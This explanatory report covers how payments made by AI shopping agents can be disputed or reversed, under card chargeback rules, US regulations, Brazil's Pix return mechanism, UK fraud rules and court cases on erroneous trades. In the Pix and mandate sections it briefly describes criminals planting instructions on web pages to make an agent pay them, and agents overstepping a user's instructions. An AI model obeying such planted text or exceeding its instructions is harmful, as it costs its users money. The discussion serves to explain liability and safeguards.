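A formal Mastercard dispute can run for 130 days before the network begins to decide it, if both sides use all their time. According to a merchant guide from the payment processor Elavon, the shop's side has 45 days to answer the dispute, the user's bank has 45 days to challenge the answer, the shop's side has another 30 days to respond, and the bank has 10 days to request a ruling.

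This gives the user plenty of time to review purchases. Someone who notices the shoes only on a monthly statement can still dispute them, whereas Lobstar Wilde's transfer was final in seconds. But the shop may have a sale reversed months later, when it has already paid tax and wages on it.

### What a chargeback costs the shop

A chargeback returns the user's money, but the shop doesn't automatically get the shoes back. Suppose the shop paid $60 for them, delivery costs $8 each way, and the shop's bank charges $20 for each dispute, whoever wins. These figures are invented and leave out ordinary card fees.

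| Outcome | Shop's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| User keeps the shoes and pays | +$32 |
| User returns the shoes and the shop resells them | −$16 |
| User wins a chargeback and keeps the shoes | −$88 |
| Shop wins the dispute | +$12 |

The shop needs almost three ordinary sales to make up for one lost chargeback. A return costs it much less, so a user who simply dislikes the shoes should try returning them first. Elavon's guide tells shops not to issue a refund once a chargeback has begun, presumably because they could pay twice.

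### When an agent's mistake counts as authorised

In the United States, the user's legal rights depend on how the agent paid.

| Payment | Main rule | Protection against unauthorised payments | Problem when an agent oversteps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Regulation Z | User owes at most $50 | No protection if the agent had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" |
| Debit card or consumer bank transfer | Regulation E | User owes up to $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, up to $500 within 60 days, and possibly everything after that | A payment may count as authorised if the user gave the agent access to the account |
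| Wire transfer or business payment | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | Depends on the security procedure agreed with the bank | The customer is generally bound if the bank followed a reasonable procedure in good faith |

Under Regulation E's exception, if someone lends a friend a debit card to withdraw $20 and the friend withdraws $200, the bank can treat the whole withdrawal as authorised. The cardholder can tell the bank that the friend no longer has permission, but this only protects against later withdrawals. The exception does not apply if a thief got the card through fraud or robbery.

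Lawyers disagree about how firmly this applies to software. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, treats the question as largely settled between a user and a bank. The full text on Mondaq states that a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is a person or AI. In *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), the Consumer Bankers Association calls the position under Regulation Z "at best, unclear" and asks whether giving an agent access to an account triggers Regulation E's exception.

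Goodwin's reading is persuasive when the user has given the agent a card number or a bank password. It is weaker for newer systems in which the agent never holds either. For example, Stripe and OpenAI's payment protocol gives the agent a token that works only at one shop and for one total, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. A user could argue that a token for a $100 purchase gives the agent no authority for anything else. But that argument wouldn't help with the shoes, because the agent stayed within the limit.

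Both regulations require the bank to prove that a payment was authorised. This helps a user whose card was stolen much more than one who admits connecting the agent and complains only about what it bought. FBT Gibbons calls such purchases "misauthorized" and gives the example of an agent buying the wrong replacement filter at twice the price.

Regulation Z also lets credit card users dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The shop delivered what the agent ordered, so the second ground looks weak. The user could send the shoes back unworn and argue that they never accepted them, but that argument would be much weaker if they had worn the shoes for a week before objecting. Regulation E gives debit card users no equivalent right, though the card networks' own rules offer chargebacks on debit cards too.

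Article 4A is the strictest rule. Wagner and Mushahwar describe a company whose purchasing agent sends a payment after someone alters the agent's instructions. If the bank followed the agreed security procedure, the company generally bears the loss, even though nobody at the company approved the payment. The company can ask for the money back but cannot use a chargeback to recover it.

An agent could also pay in stablecoins, digital currencies designed to keep a fixed value. FBT Gibbons notes that some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but usually do so only when a court or the police request it. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower fees will choose payment methods with weaker protection. A user can prevent this by telling the agent to use a credit card, which is probably wise for expensive purchases.

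### UETA and the right to correct an error

Another law might let the user cancel the purchase itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, says that computer programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. But section 10(b), numbered 10(2) in some versions, lets an individual escape the effect of certain mistakes. All of these conditions must hold:

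- The individual made the error while dealing with the "electronic agent" of another person. The term covers any automated system, including an ordinary online checkout.
- The system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- On learning of the error, the individual promptly told the other party about it and said that they did not intend to be bound.
- The individual takes reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the other party asks.
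- The individual has not used the goods or benefited from them.

Suppose a person ordering shoes on a shop's website types 11 instead of 1, and the site takes the order without a confirmation page. The person can cancel by telling the shop quickly and returning the shoes unused.

The rule fits the agent's purchase badly. The agent chose the wrong shoes, so the user arguably made no error. The law also refers to the electronic agent "of another person" (wording that appears in Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook*, 2025), but this agent was working for the user. The shop's checkout does belong to another person, but it probably displayed the order before taking payment. Only the agent saw that page, and the law does not specify whether this counts as an opportunity for the user.

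Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, read the rule more favourably to users. They apply it to companies that offer shopping agents, and say that users may reverse a purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the mistake. This reading is possible if the company that runs the agent counts as the other person. But the user would then have to notify that company and return the shoes to it, although it never sold them. It is also unclear why the shop should lose a sale because of an agent it did not supply. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the law here is largely untested.

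They also point out that a contract cannot remove this right, so a disclaimer in the agent's terms of service may not protect the company. Giving users a chance to correct the order would be safer. For example, an agent could show the user the shoes and wait an hour before ordering. Stern and Greenwood ask how long this period should be, and the law does not set a length. Even if courts decide that section 10(b) never covers a buyer's own agent, the delay would catch some mistakes before the shop packed anything.

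### What the card networks promise

Visa added rules for agents to its public rulebook in April 2026. According to Goodwin, a company that lets agents pay must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records. Visa's *Security and Trust* gives the instruction "Buy these shoes, but don't spend over 100 USD" and says that Visa's network checks each agent's purchase in real time. This check would stop a $140 purchase, but it would not have stopped the $100 pair, because the user had asked for a good deal and had not named any shoes.

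TinyFish's *When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter from a company that sells AI agents, quotes a clause in the rules that makes cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Chargebacks* reports that the edition of 24 October 2026 assigns the same responsibility and requires order confirmations covering 120 days, but has no separate procedure for disputes about agents. Chargeflow sells help with chargebacks, so it gains if shops find the rules confusing, but its description of the clause matches TinyFish's.

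Visa's clause cannot take away rights that federal law gives cardholders, but it could influence the many disputes that banks settle under network rules without going to court. Visa also leaves proprietary and security details out of the public edition of its rules, so users and shops cannot read everything that banks must follow.

Mastercard has put less about agents in writing than Visa has. FBT Gibbons found that in spring 2026 Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, while Visa's did. Mastercard's (2026) general rulebook, issued in June, has sections on a cardholder's right to dispute a charge and on liability for unauthorised use. Mastercard's provisions for agents are mostly in separate programmes such as Agent Pay, which issues payment tokens to agents. Mastercard reports that in New Zealand's first such purchase, of cinema tickets, the user's bank, the cinema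 and the cinema's bank could all see that an agent was paying. That would help a bank rule out a stolen card, but not decide whether the agent had bought the tickets the user wanted.

American Express goes further by promising to cover mistakes by registered agents. The terms in *The next generation of commerce* apply to credit cards it issues in the United States. The agent must send American Express a statement, authenticated by the user, of what the user wanted. If the purchase differs from that statement, the user must first try to return it. American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable charges caused by the mistake.

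The requirement to try a return first is sensible, because the shop may get its shoes back. But American Express says it may reject claims based on subjective wording, such as "best" or "really nice", so a claim over a request for the "best deal on running shoes" could well fail. The claim would be much stronger if the user had asked for a particular model in size 9 and the agent had bought size 8.

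In November 2026, Kiplinger described American Express as the only credit card provider offering this protection. The company says on its website that it will protect customers "in the future" and promises full terms later, so users should check that the cover has started before relying on it. When Fortune (2026) asked what the promise would cost, American Express executive Luke Gebb said that agents would improve and that confident customers would spend more on the network. He may be right, but his answer did not include an estimate of how many claims the company expects.

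### Signed mandates and vague instructions

Several companies hope to settle disputes with better records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), for example, uses digitally signed statements called mandates. An Intent Mandate records what the user wants and the limits on the purchase, and a Cart Mandate records the exact items and price. The signatures let others check who approved each mandate and whether anyone has changed it since.

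If a user is present when an agent buys shoes for them, they can approve the final cart, which gives the shop strong evidence that they agreed to that particular pair. If they are away, they sign the intent in advance, and the agent completes the cart when it finds a pair that meets the conditions. The shop then has evidence only that the user agreed to shoes of some kind.

Mastercard and Google launched a related system, Verifiable Intent, on 5 March 2026. It links the user's identity, the instructions and the result in one record, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* explains that the proof travels with the payment, so the banks don't have to reconstruct it months later.

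These records work well for facts that a program can compare. If the user signed for size 9 at up to $100 and the cart shows size 8 at $140, the agent clearly broke its instructions. But a signature can't settle what "best deal" means, since one user might want the lowest price and another the biggest discount on an expensive brand. A log could show that the agent compared twelve pairs and ranked the pair it bought first, but the user can still say that the ranking was wrong.

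More detailed instructions help only up to a point. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight meeting every condition the user set, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and recheck their bags. Any experienced traveller would see the problem, but the user hadn't specified that the ticket had to be usable. TinyFish's *The chargeback form has no box for this* uses the same case to argue that the card networks' published categories of evidence do not cover a purchase that stays within every limit and is still useless.

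FBT Gibbons says that mandates counter attacks that change an agent's instructions on their way to the shop. But mandates, like TessPay's protected hardware, can't stop a malicious web page from misleading the agent.

The agent's provider usually holds the most complete record, but the provider may be one of the parties the user blames. Users should therefore keep their own copy of what they asked for, as ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* also advises.

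### The merchants' case

Shops have reason to fear that agents will make false disputes easier. In a false dispute, which the industry calls "friendly fraud", a real customer receives the right goods and then tells the bank that something was wrong. A customer who regrets buying shoes can now blame the agent, and the shop cannot know what the customer asked the agent to buy. Michael Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, argues in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce* that false disputes may thrive while responsibility for an agent's mistakes remains unsettled.

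Banks also have a reason to side with their customers. Javelin's *Chargebacks* (2026), published on Mastercard's website, reports a survey in which 76% of card issuers said that customers used their cards more after winning a non-fraud dispute. Only 27% said that card use fell after customers lost one. Mekkaoui, in *Chargebacks*, complains that merchants often have to argue against a refund that the bank has already given.

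Some of the shops' existing defences may work less well with agents. Visa lets a shop contest a fraud claim by showing earlier purchases that the customer did not dispute and that came from the same device or internet address. An agent often runs in a data centre, so its purchases may not match the device or address the customer used before. The shop would need the mandate or the agent's verified identity instead, and a small shop may not have software that stores either.

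It is still unknown how many disputes purchases by AI agents cause. Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019, according to Shaping Tomorrow. Visa says it analyses over 200 billion transactions a year, so that is roughly one dispute for every 2,000 payments. The count includes genuine complaints and does not separate purchases by agents. Card use has also grown, so the increase does not show that the dispute rate has risen. Warnings of a sharp rise in agent disputes come largely from companies that sell dispute services, such as Chargeflow and Chargebacks911.

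Even so, a modest rise would matter to a shop with thin margins. In the earlier example, the shop makes $32 on a good sale and loses $88 on a chargeback. If 1% of orders end in lost chargebacks, it has to raise its price by about $1.21 to keep its average profit at $32 per order. At 5%, it has to add about $6.32. Customers who never use an agent pay the higher price too.

Unpredictable disputes are harder to manage than frequent ones. If the shop sets its price expecting a 1% dispute rate and the true rate is 5%, its average profit falls from $32 to about $27 an order, and it may not find out for months. Goodwin adds that a shop with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose its ability to take cards. A small merchant quoted by Visa in 2023 said the money lost in a dispute could determine whether the business made payroll.

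Large shops can protect themselves by making the agent's provider agree to cover disputed orders, but Goodwin doubts that small ones have enough bargaining power. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that an enforcement attorney from New York argued at a November 2026 conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The advantage is that the loss would fall on the company best able to improve the agent.

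At present, a user who wants a provider to pay may have to bring a claim for breach of contract. People at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many consumers would pursue small claims, because of the legal costs and because providers' terms often rule out group lawsuits. Few people will bring a claim over a $100 pair of shoes, so the user or the shop will probably bear most of these losses.

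## Recovering instant bank payments: Brazil's Pix

A shop can lose the money from a card payment months later, but the recipient of an instant bank transfer has the money within seconds and can spend it or move it on immediately. Brazil's central bank launched Pix, one of the largest instant transfer systems, in November 2020. In 2025 Pix carried almost 80 billion payments worth more than R$35 trillion (about $6.3 trillion), according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026).

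Pix also has a formal process for getting money back, the Mecanismo Especial de Devolução (special return mechanism), or MED. It recovered an average of 9.3% of the contested money in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025).

### Why nobody can cancel a completed transfer

When a user confirms a Pix payment, the user's bank sends the order to a settlement system run by the central bank. That system moves the money between the two banks and notifies both. The recipient's bank then credits the recipient. After that, only a new payment in the opposite direction (a compensating action) can return the money.

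Recipients can voluntarily return a payment, in full or in parts, within 90 days. MED, Pix's special return mechanism, is for cases where they refuse. Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix* requires banks to include a clause in customer contracts that lets them freeze and debit money after a claim without asking each time, and customers who reject the clause lose their accounts.

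The bank can debit only the money in the recipient's account and normally can't overdraw it. An economist warns in Exame's *Como funcionam as novas regras do Pix para devolver dinheiro?* (2026) that the bank can't recover money a criminal has withdrawn at a cash machine.

Suppose a fraudster tricks an agent into sending R$1,000 (about $180) at 2 a.m. and withdraws the money in cash at 2:05. The user finds out at 8 a.m. and has 80 days to complain, but the effective review window was the five minutes before the withdrawal.

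### From complaint to return

A fraud claim goes through six steps:

1. **Complaint.** The user reports the payment to their bank. Since October 2025, banks have had to let individuals do this in the app without speaking to anyone.
2. **Notice.** The user's bank opens a case before checking whether the claim is true or asking for a police report. The central bank recommends doing this within 10 minutes and requires it within 30 minutes in 95% of cases. The central directory of Pix accounts then automatically notifies the recipient's bank.
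3. **Freeze.** The recipient's bank immediately freezes the amount requested, or the whole balance if there is less. It also freezes new money that arrives during the analysis, up to the same amount.
4. **Analysis.** The recipient's bank has seven days to decide whether its customer committed fraud. If it decides not, it releases the money.
5. **Request.** If the bank confirms the fraud, the user's bank has 72 hours to start the return. If it misses this deadline, the case closes and the recipient regains access to the money.
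6. **Return.** The recipient's bank has six hours to send back what it has frozen, which may be all of the claim, part of it or nothing.

The process takes about eleven days at most. A court's freezing order takes priority over MED, but the recipient's credit card bills and loan payments do not.

The central bank's guide no longer requires the bank to keep seizing new deposits for up to 90 days, though an economist quoted by Exame says the bank can do so. Since October 2025, once a bank confirms fraud, the directory has blocked the account's Pix key, the identifier people use to pay it. This makes the account less useful to the criminal, but it also means a victim who gets a partial return is unlikely to receive more later.

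Freezing the money before investigating gives the victim a better chance of recovering it but can harm honest recipients. A shop wrongly accused of fraud could lose the use of the money for a week while its bank investigates.

If the recipient's account is empty, neither bank has to cover the loss. A bank is liable only if it mishandled a genuine fraud, for example if the recipient's bank rejected the claim or the user's bank failed to request the return. In most cases, the victim bears whatever Pix's Special Return Mechanism (MED) does not recover.

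### Blocking a payment before anyone complains

The recipient's bank can also act on its own suspicion. Under a rule called the precautionary block, it credits the payment but stops the recipient from using the money for up to 72 hours. If the bank confirms fraud in that time, it sends the money back, and otherwise it lets the recipient use the money. Banks have had this power over personal accounts since November 2021 and over business accounts since September 2025.

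Each bank decides for itself what counts as suspicious. Because a bank has very little time to assess an incoming payment, the central bank suggests checking customers' fraud records in advance, perhaps monthly, and automatically blocking payments to those with many confirmed reports.

The precautionary block works even if the payer hasn't noticed the payment, which makes it valuable for payments by agents. But it depends on the recipient looking suspicious. If an agent mistypes a Pix key and sends R$5,000 to a retired teacher with a clean record, the teacher's bank has no reason to block the payment.

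An honest recipient can end the wait by returning the full amount during the block. The payer can then pay another way, which helps if the payment is urgent.

### Following money through later accounts

MED could originally recover money only from the first account that received it, so a fraudster could defeat it by moving the money to another account. A Gazeta do Acre's *Fui vítima de golpe, posso ter meu dinheiro de volta?* (2024) reports that Brazil's banking federation, Febraban, proposed an extension and that talks with the central bank began in 2024. The new version, MED 2.0, maps the payments that followed the disputed one and notifies each bank involved.

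Suppose a victim sends R$1,000 to account A. The fraudster leaves R$50 there, sends R$700 to account B and spends R$250 at an honest shop. When the notices go out, account B still holds R$400. The old version of MED could recover only the R$50 in account A, while the new one can recover R$450 if both banks confirm fraud. The shop keeps its R$250, because MED does not take money from sellers who acted in good faith.

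If account B's bank decides that its customer did nothing wrong, it releases the R$400, and the directory cancels any notices for accounts that received money only through B. The banks that confirm fraud return money one after another, each within six hours, until they have covered the claim or run out of frozen funds.

Tracing through several accounts began on 11 May 2026. The timetable in Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) shows that cases covered only the first account until then, and the central bank later confirmed the date, as Jornal de Brasília's *BC esclarece informação sobre Mecanismo Especial de Devolução 2 0* (2026) reports. The Rio Times' *Brazil Pix Refund Dispute Window Now 80 Days* (2026) instead dates the tracing to February 2026, when the new procedure became compulsory.

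### How much comes back

The share of requests that banks accept and the recovery rate both describe MED's results, and they are easy to confuse.

| Period | Requests | Share of contested money returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.7 million | 6% |
| 2023 | 2.56 million, of which banks granted 32% | – |
| First half of 2024 | Over 2 million, of which banks rejected nearly 70% | – |
| 2025 | – | 9.3% |

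The 2022 figures come from Silverguard's *Estudo Golpes com Pix* (2023), and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from Itabira Online. Both sources used central bank data.

A granted request may return very little. If banks granted 32% of requests in 2025, as in 2023, and those requests were of average size, a successful claimant got back about 29% of the money. Banks also record a request as rejected when the recipient's account is empty or closed, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the bank doubted the victim.

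Silverguard puts reported losses in 2022 at about R$3.1 billion, so a 6% return is roughly R$190 million. The company estimates true losses were four times as high, because many victims had never heard of MED or didn't report small amounts. If victims who didn't report recovered nothing, only about 1.5% of all stolen money came back. Silverguard's business is scam protection, so it has a reason to estimate high, but the official rate does leave out people who never file a claim.

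These figures all predate tracing beyond the first account, so they are a baseline for MED 2.0 and don't show whether it works. In March 2026 the central bank was still developing ways to measure MED 2.0's effectiveness. A fair test would compare the share of money returned before and after 11 May. Counting accepted requests could be misleading, because tracing may produce many small returns from accounts that the old version never reached.

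Tracing should raise the 9.3%, since fraudsters can no longer keep the money just by moving it to a second account. But they can respond by withdrawing cash sooner or spending the money at honest shops, and tracing can't recover it in either case.

### Which mistakes qualify

MED covers fraud and some faults by banks. It does not let people cancel a payment they regret.

| What happened | Remedy |
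|---|---|
| A fraudster tricked the user into paying | MED applies, even if the user entered a password |
| The user's bank sent a payment twice or sent the wrong amount | The recipient's bank has 48 hours to return the money, if it is still there |
| The user's bank made a recurring payment that broke the terms the user had authorised | The user's bank refunds it from its own money within 24 hours |
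| The user paid the wrong person, paid twice or changed their mind | None under MED |
| Goods arrived late or disappointed the buyer | None under MED |

Correio Braziliense's *Como recuperar dinheiro transferido por engano ou golpe no sistema Pix* (2026) says MED also covers payments with a mistyped key or amount. The central bank's guide and Tarde's *BC amplia prazo para contestar devolução de Pix para 80 dias* both exclude these errors. The guide is the better authority because it tells banks which claims to reject.

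The guide has no separate rule for AI agents, but a payment that a user's own agent sent by mistake almost certainly counts as the user's error, because the bank received a valid order and carried it out correctly. If an agent crashes, loses its record of a payment and pays again, the user has "repeated" the payment and MED doesn't apply, although it would apply to the same duplicate payment if the bank's computers had caused it.

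If a criminal hijacks an agent by planting instructions on a web page, and the agent pays the criminal, the user has a good argument that the payment was fraud, because MED covers both payments that fraudsters start themselves and payments they trick people into making. The user should report it immediately and keep the agent's logs, since the recipient's bank has to decide whether its customer committed fraud.

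After an honest mistake, the user has to ask the recipient to return the money. Correio Braziliense reports that keeping money received by mistake is a crime in Brazil and that the payer can sue in a small claims court. This gives the user some leverage over a recipient who can be identified, but suing takes much longer than eleven days and may not be worth it for a small payment.

Limits set in advance are more useful here. Brazilian banks must cap Pix payments from a device the customer hasn't registered at R$200 each and R$1,000 a day. A user could ask the bank for a similarly low limit on the account an agent uses. Some banks offer automatic transfers between a customer's own accounts. An agent restricted to these could move money to the wrong one of those accounts, but not to a stranger's.

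### Refund requests that are scams

MED has also given criminals a new way to steal from shops. A criminal pays a shop R$500, says the payment was a mistake and asks for the money back through a new transfer, often to a different key. Once the shop has sent the money, the criminal reports the first payment as fraud. If the banks accept the claim, MED takes another R$500 from the shop, leaving it with a net loss of R$500.

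Since 1 September 2026, a recipient has had 80 days to contest such a return, up from 30. The shop's bank can then open its own case against the criminal, but the money may already be gone.

The central bank advises shops to refund customers only through the banking app's refund function, which is tied to the original payment and returns the money to the account it came from. A shop that lets an AI agent handle refunds should let it use that function but not make new transfers. Then, even if the criminal's story fooled the agent, the refund would not cause the double loss.

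### Delay and reimbursement in the United Kingdom

In October 2024, the United Kingdom introduced one rule that gives banks more time to stop fraudulent transfers and another that makes them repay victims.

British banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day, and most transfers take seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to hold an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party, such as the police. It normally has to tell the customer why the payment is delayed, and it is liable for any resulting interest or charges.

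This hold is stronger than Brazil's precautionary block in one respect, because the money is still with the payer's bank, which can ask the customer what the payment is for. If the customer has delegated the task to an agent, the bank should still ask the customer directly, because an agent that a fraudster has deceived would probably confirm the payment.

Since 7 October 2024, banks have also had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer. The rule covers consumers, very small businesses and small charities, for payments between UK accounts, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim has 13 months to claim, and the bank normally has five business days to pay, though it can pause that deadline to gather information. It can deduct up to £100 and refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, but neither exception applies to vulnerable customers. The sending and receiving banks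 each pay half.

The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced the rule, reported that victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases during the first three months. This figure isn't directly comparable with Brazil's 9.3% because it includes money that banks paid out of their own funds. If British banks recovered 9.3% of the stolen money, fraudsters would keep £907 of every £1,000 stolen. Victims would still receive £860, made up of the £93 recovered and £767 from the banks.

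| Rule | When it applies | Limit | Who bears the loss if the money is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's precautionary block | After the recipient's bank receives the money | 72 hours | Usually the payer |
| Brazil's MED | After a complaint | 80 days to complain | Usually the payer |
| UK payment delay | Before the money leaves | Fourth business day | Nobody, if the bank stops the payment |
| UK reimbursement | After a complaint | £85,000 | Mostly the two banks |

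Reimbursement may still reduce fraud over time, because a British receiving bank that has to pay half of each loss has a strong reason to close accounts that criminals use. A Brazilian bank, by contrast, pays nothing if it handles the claim correctly and finds the account empty. The £100 deduction and the exception for gross negligence limit moral hazard among British customers.

Neither British rule covers an agent's honest mistake. The bank can use the longer delay only if it suspects fraud, and the reimbursement rule applies only when a fraudster has deceived the customer. If an agent enters the wrong account number, the bank has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money, but it doesn't have to replace it.

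## Cancelling completed trades and rewinding a ledger

Brazilian banks can take money back from a recipient's account because their customers accepted a clause allowing it. Operators of trading systems sometimes reverse transactions without such a clause, after the other party has resold what it received. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a cryptocurrency exchange's reversal of 13 trades between computer programs.

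### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

Quoine ran the exchange and also made about 98% of its market-making trades, which come from standing offers that other customers can accept at any time. Its Quoter Program based these offers on prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have reported the fault was switched off.

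The existing orders ran out over the next six days. On the night of 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, could no longer cover the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best prices still on offer, which came from B2C2, a trading firm.

B2C2's program normally calculated its price from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when the program had too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12.4 it would have received at the market rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange's software didn't check the balance and so sold some 3,000 on Pulsar's behalf.

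At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the transfers, and B2C2 sued.

### Why the reversal breached the contract

Four of the five judges decided that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under Quoine's own terms, filling an order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its customers, but the judges found no such limit in the wording.

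Quoine also relied on a page of risk warnings, posted on its website a month earlier, which said it might cancel a trade made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that Quoine could not change the contract this way without telling customers that their terms had changed. Even if the warning had been part of the contract, they would have applied it only when a fault in Quoine's system produced a price the customer had not intended. A broader reading would have let Quoine cancel any trade it considered unreasonable. B2C2's program had offered exactly the price Boonen gave it, so the warning would not have covered its trades.

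Finally, Quoine asked the court to read into the contract an unwritten power to reverse abnormal trades. Singapore courts add an unwritten term only to fill a gap, and this contract had no gap on the point because its terms made completed trades "irreversible".

An exchange that wants to reverse trades therefore needs to write this power into its terms and tell its customers about it. Quoine lacked this power and was liable for damages, with the amount left to a later hearing. The trial judge declined to order it to hand over the bitcoin because the price had risen so much that doing so would have caused it substantial hardship.

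### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Quoine's main defence was that the trades were invalid because Pulsar and Tomita had made a mistake. Singapore law offers two kinds of relief for a one-sided mistake. If the other party actually knew about a mistake over a basic term such as the price, the contract is void, as though it had never existed. If the other party only ought to have known, and also behaved unconscionably, the contract is voidable, meaning it stands unless a court sets it aside.

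This was difficult to apply because nobody on either side knew about the trades until they were complete. The majority looked instead at the state of mind of Boonen, who had programmed B2C2's software. The software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output, and its behaviour followed from his choices. The judges asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that.

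They found that he was not. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had already lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He did not know about Quoine's fault, and his email suggested that he was surprised, which would be odd if he had set a trap.

Anything a programmer or operator learns before the trade also counts, so a firm that discovers a fault in someone else's system can't safely leave its program running to profit from the fault.

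The majority also doubted that there had been a relevant mistake. Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange was working properly, but the programs on both sides had arrived at the price as designed.

This test suits a simple trading program much better than an AI agent. A language model can respond differently to the same request, and it may offer a price that neither its developer nor its user chose. The trial judge expected the law to develop for cases where a computer might be said to have "a mind of its own". A court could examine what the user knew, but an instruction such as "get the best price you can" gives very little evidence of that. The test may also favour programmers who give little thought to when someone might accept an extreme price, although a court can still consider what they should have foreseen.

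### The dissent and the bitcoin already sold

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have concluded. Boonen had recognised a breakdown soon after seeing the trades, and nothing in the wider market could explain the price. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", and argued that people who use them do not agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction. In his view, it was unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall once it knew what had happened.

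The majority considered it artificial to imagine what the traders would have thought if they had met. Both sides had chosen to let programs trade for them, and neither had negotiated a chance to review the result. Mance's approach seems fairer when the price is wrong by a factor of 250. It would be much harder to apply to a price only double the market rate, because a trader would not know whether they could safely rely on the deal.

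Mance preferred to treat the contract as voidable because a court can refuse to set aside a voidable contract if an innocent buyer has since acquired the property. He saw no such obstacle in this case, since nobody had argued that later sales should prevent the reversal.

Quoine acted less than a day after the mistaken trades, but B2C2's software had already sold roughly 1,000 of the bitcoin it gained from them, slightly less than a third, on nine other exchanges. Quoine could take back the bitcoin in B2C2's account, but it could not undo those sales.

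### Setting the limit before the mistake

US stock exchanges publish rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. They learned the value of a fixed rule from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, the exchanges agreed after trading closed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. They cancelled trades in 286 securities.

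A cancellation threshold chosen after the fact can hurt someone who has already acted on a trade. Suppose a share falls from $40 to $15, and a trader buys 100 shares at that price and sells them at $20 for a $500 profit. The exchange then sets the limit at 60% below the earlier price of $40, so it cancels the purchase (62.5% below) but keeps the sale (50% below). The trader still has to deliver 100 shares. If the price is back at $40, buying them costs $4,000, and the $500 profit becomes a $2,000 loss. A trader who had known the limit in advance could have avoided reselling shares that the exchange might take back.

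Under its Rule 128, the New York Stock Exchange treated a disputed trade as clearly erroneous if its price differed from a reference price by at least a set threshold. In a 2010 notice in the Federal Register, the exchange proposed special rules for events involving twenty or more securities. Further amendments, described in the Federal Register (2012), gave the exchange less freedom to depart from the published thresholds when a system failed.

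### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital accidentally tested those limits. The SEC found that Knight's software sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, which left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. According to the SEC, another Knight system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

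Knight wanted to cancel many of the trades (Better Markets, *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial*, 2012). The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six (Los Angeles Times, *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares*, 2012). In those six, it cancelled only trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 a.m. at prices at least 30% away from the opening price, according to the notice quoted by NPR (2012).

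Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) lists a cut-off of $4.68 for Wizard Software, one of the six, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A purchase at $4.68 was void, while one at $4.67 stood. The cut-off was arbitrary, but it let buyers check for themselves whether they could keep their shares.

Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined value of its unwanted positions and far below the 30% threshold. The main problem was the number of shares it traded, and most of the trades were not at prices extreme enough to be cancelled. Such a rule also wouldn't help an AI agent that bought 10,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price. Lobstar Wilde's accidental gift of tokens was also an error of quantity.

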